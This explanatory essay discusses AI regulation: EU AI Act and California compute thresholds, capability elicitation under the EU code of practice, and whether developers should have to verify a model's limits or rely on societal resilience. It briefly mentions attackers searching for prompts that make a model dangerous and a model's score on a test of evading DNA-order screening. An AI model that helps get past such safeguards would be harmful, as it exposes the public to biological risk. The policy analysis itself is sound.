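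The European Union's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model has "high-impact capabilities" if its training took more than 10^25 operations. By the usual estimate of six operations per weight per token (C = 6ND), a model with 100 billion weights passes this threshold after about 17 trillion tokens. The developer must notify the European Commission within two weeks of the model passing the threshold, or of learning that it will, which can happen before training ends. The developer may then argue that its model is an exception and poses no systemic risk. The Commission can also designate a model that took less compute as posing systemic risk. As in the companies' own policies, the developer of a large model has to argue that it lacks a capability, and the regulator doesn't have to prove otherwise.

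A voluntary code of practice from July 2025 sets out how developers can meet the resulting duties. It asks them to elicit a model's capabilities with state-of-the-art methods, including fine-tuning, scaffolds and adjustments to the computation the model uses on a task. Their elicitation should at least match what people who would misuse the model could realistically achieve. The code also asks for a safety margin to allow for weak elicitation and improvements made after the tests. These demands concern the developer's effort, which an inspector can check more easily than the absence of a capability.

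The EU AI Act's duties for general-purpose models took effect in August 2025, and the Commission gained the power to enforce them a year later. In the United States, California's Transparency in Frontier AI Act has applied since January 2026 and covers models trained with more than 10^26 operations. Anthropic lists both the California act and the EU code of practice among the rules its compliance framework covers.

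The main criticism of these thresholds is that compute has become a worse guide to ability, as Kaplan argued. On compute alone, most of the Claude models released in 2026 would seem to fall outside California's definition of a frontier model. Both laws count compute from post-training as well as pretraining, but the total doesn't show how much went into reinforcement learning.

In *Training Compute Thresholds* (2024), Lennart Heim and Leonie Koessler defend training compute as a first filter for choosing which models deserve closer scrutiny, but argue against using it alone to decide what safeguards a model needs. That seems the right role for it. Testing a weak model unnecessarily wastes some money, but if the filter misses a strong model, perhaps no one will be required to test it. A regulator should therefore set the threshold low and move it as training methods improve. Even then, a model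 below the threshold could be dangerous, although the law doesn't presume that it is.

### Is verification the right standard?

Some people regard all of this as a poor substitute. *A Narrow Path* and Bagiński's Bounded AI reflect the view that developers should not build a system unless someone can establish limits on what it can do. Supporters of this view could cite OpenAI, which defined a Critical level of cybersecurity capability, found that a model had reached it, and released the model with safeguards. If crossing a threshold only leads to more safeguards, and nobody can verify those either, the thresholds may never stop development or release.

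A common answer is that no complex technology meets the standard. Regulators approve medicines after trials on perhaps a few thousand people, and some rare side effects appear only when millions take the medicine. Engineers can't test an airliner in every combination of weather, wear and human error. Society uses medicines and airliners because it tests them seriously, introduces them in stages, watches for problems and can withdraw them.

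In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (November 2026), Sayash Kapoor, Rishi Bommasani and Arvind Narayanan give a broader reason for putting less weight on the model itself. They call AI transformative and expect its capabilities to keep improving quickly, but argue that the pace of its effects will depend more on how people and organisations change. They want institutional reform and call societal resilience the most neglected defence against AI risks. For biological weapons, resilience might mean better disease surveillance and stricter screening of DNA orders.

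Defenders of the strict standard can reply that models differ from medicines in important ways. A drug's rare side effect harms some of the people who take it, but nobody searches for a dose that would turn the drug into a weapon, as attackers search for a prompt that makes a model dangerous. A regulator can also recall a drug, while nobody can recall a model's weights once other people have copies. Clymer and colleagues say that the acceptable probability of a harm should fall as its severity grows. For the worst harms, it might have to be lower than any red team's judgement could support.

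The best argument on the other side is that verifying a model protects against only that model. If Anthropic proved that Claude could not help design a virus, a competitor's model might still be able to, and so might next year's open-weight model. Screening DNA orders works against all of them, and against people who use no AI. A ban on unbounded systems would need agreement among every country able to build one, whereas a country can start improving its hospitals and software on its own.

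Relying on resilience also requires a forecast about capabilities, because the screening of DNA orders must improve faster than models learn to defeat it. Without its safeguards, GPT-6.2 Astra scored 69.8% on SecureBio's test of evading this screening, slightly below its predecessor's 72.8%.

The strict standard seems most persuasive for powerful models whose weights anyone can download. The developer of such a model can't monitor its users, repair a classifier or withdraw the model, so if it turns out to have a catastrophic ability, only society's other defences remain. Relying on safeguards is easier to defend for a model that runs on the developer's own servers, provided that the harm would be limited or that someone would notice misuse in time to stop it.
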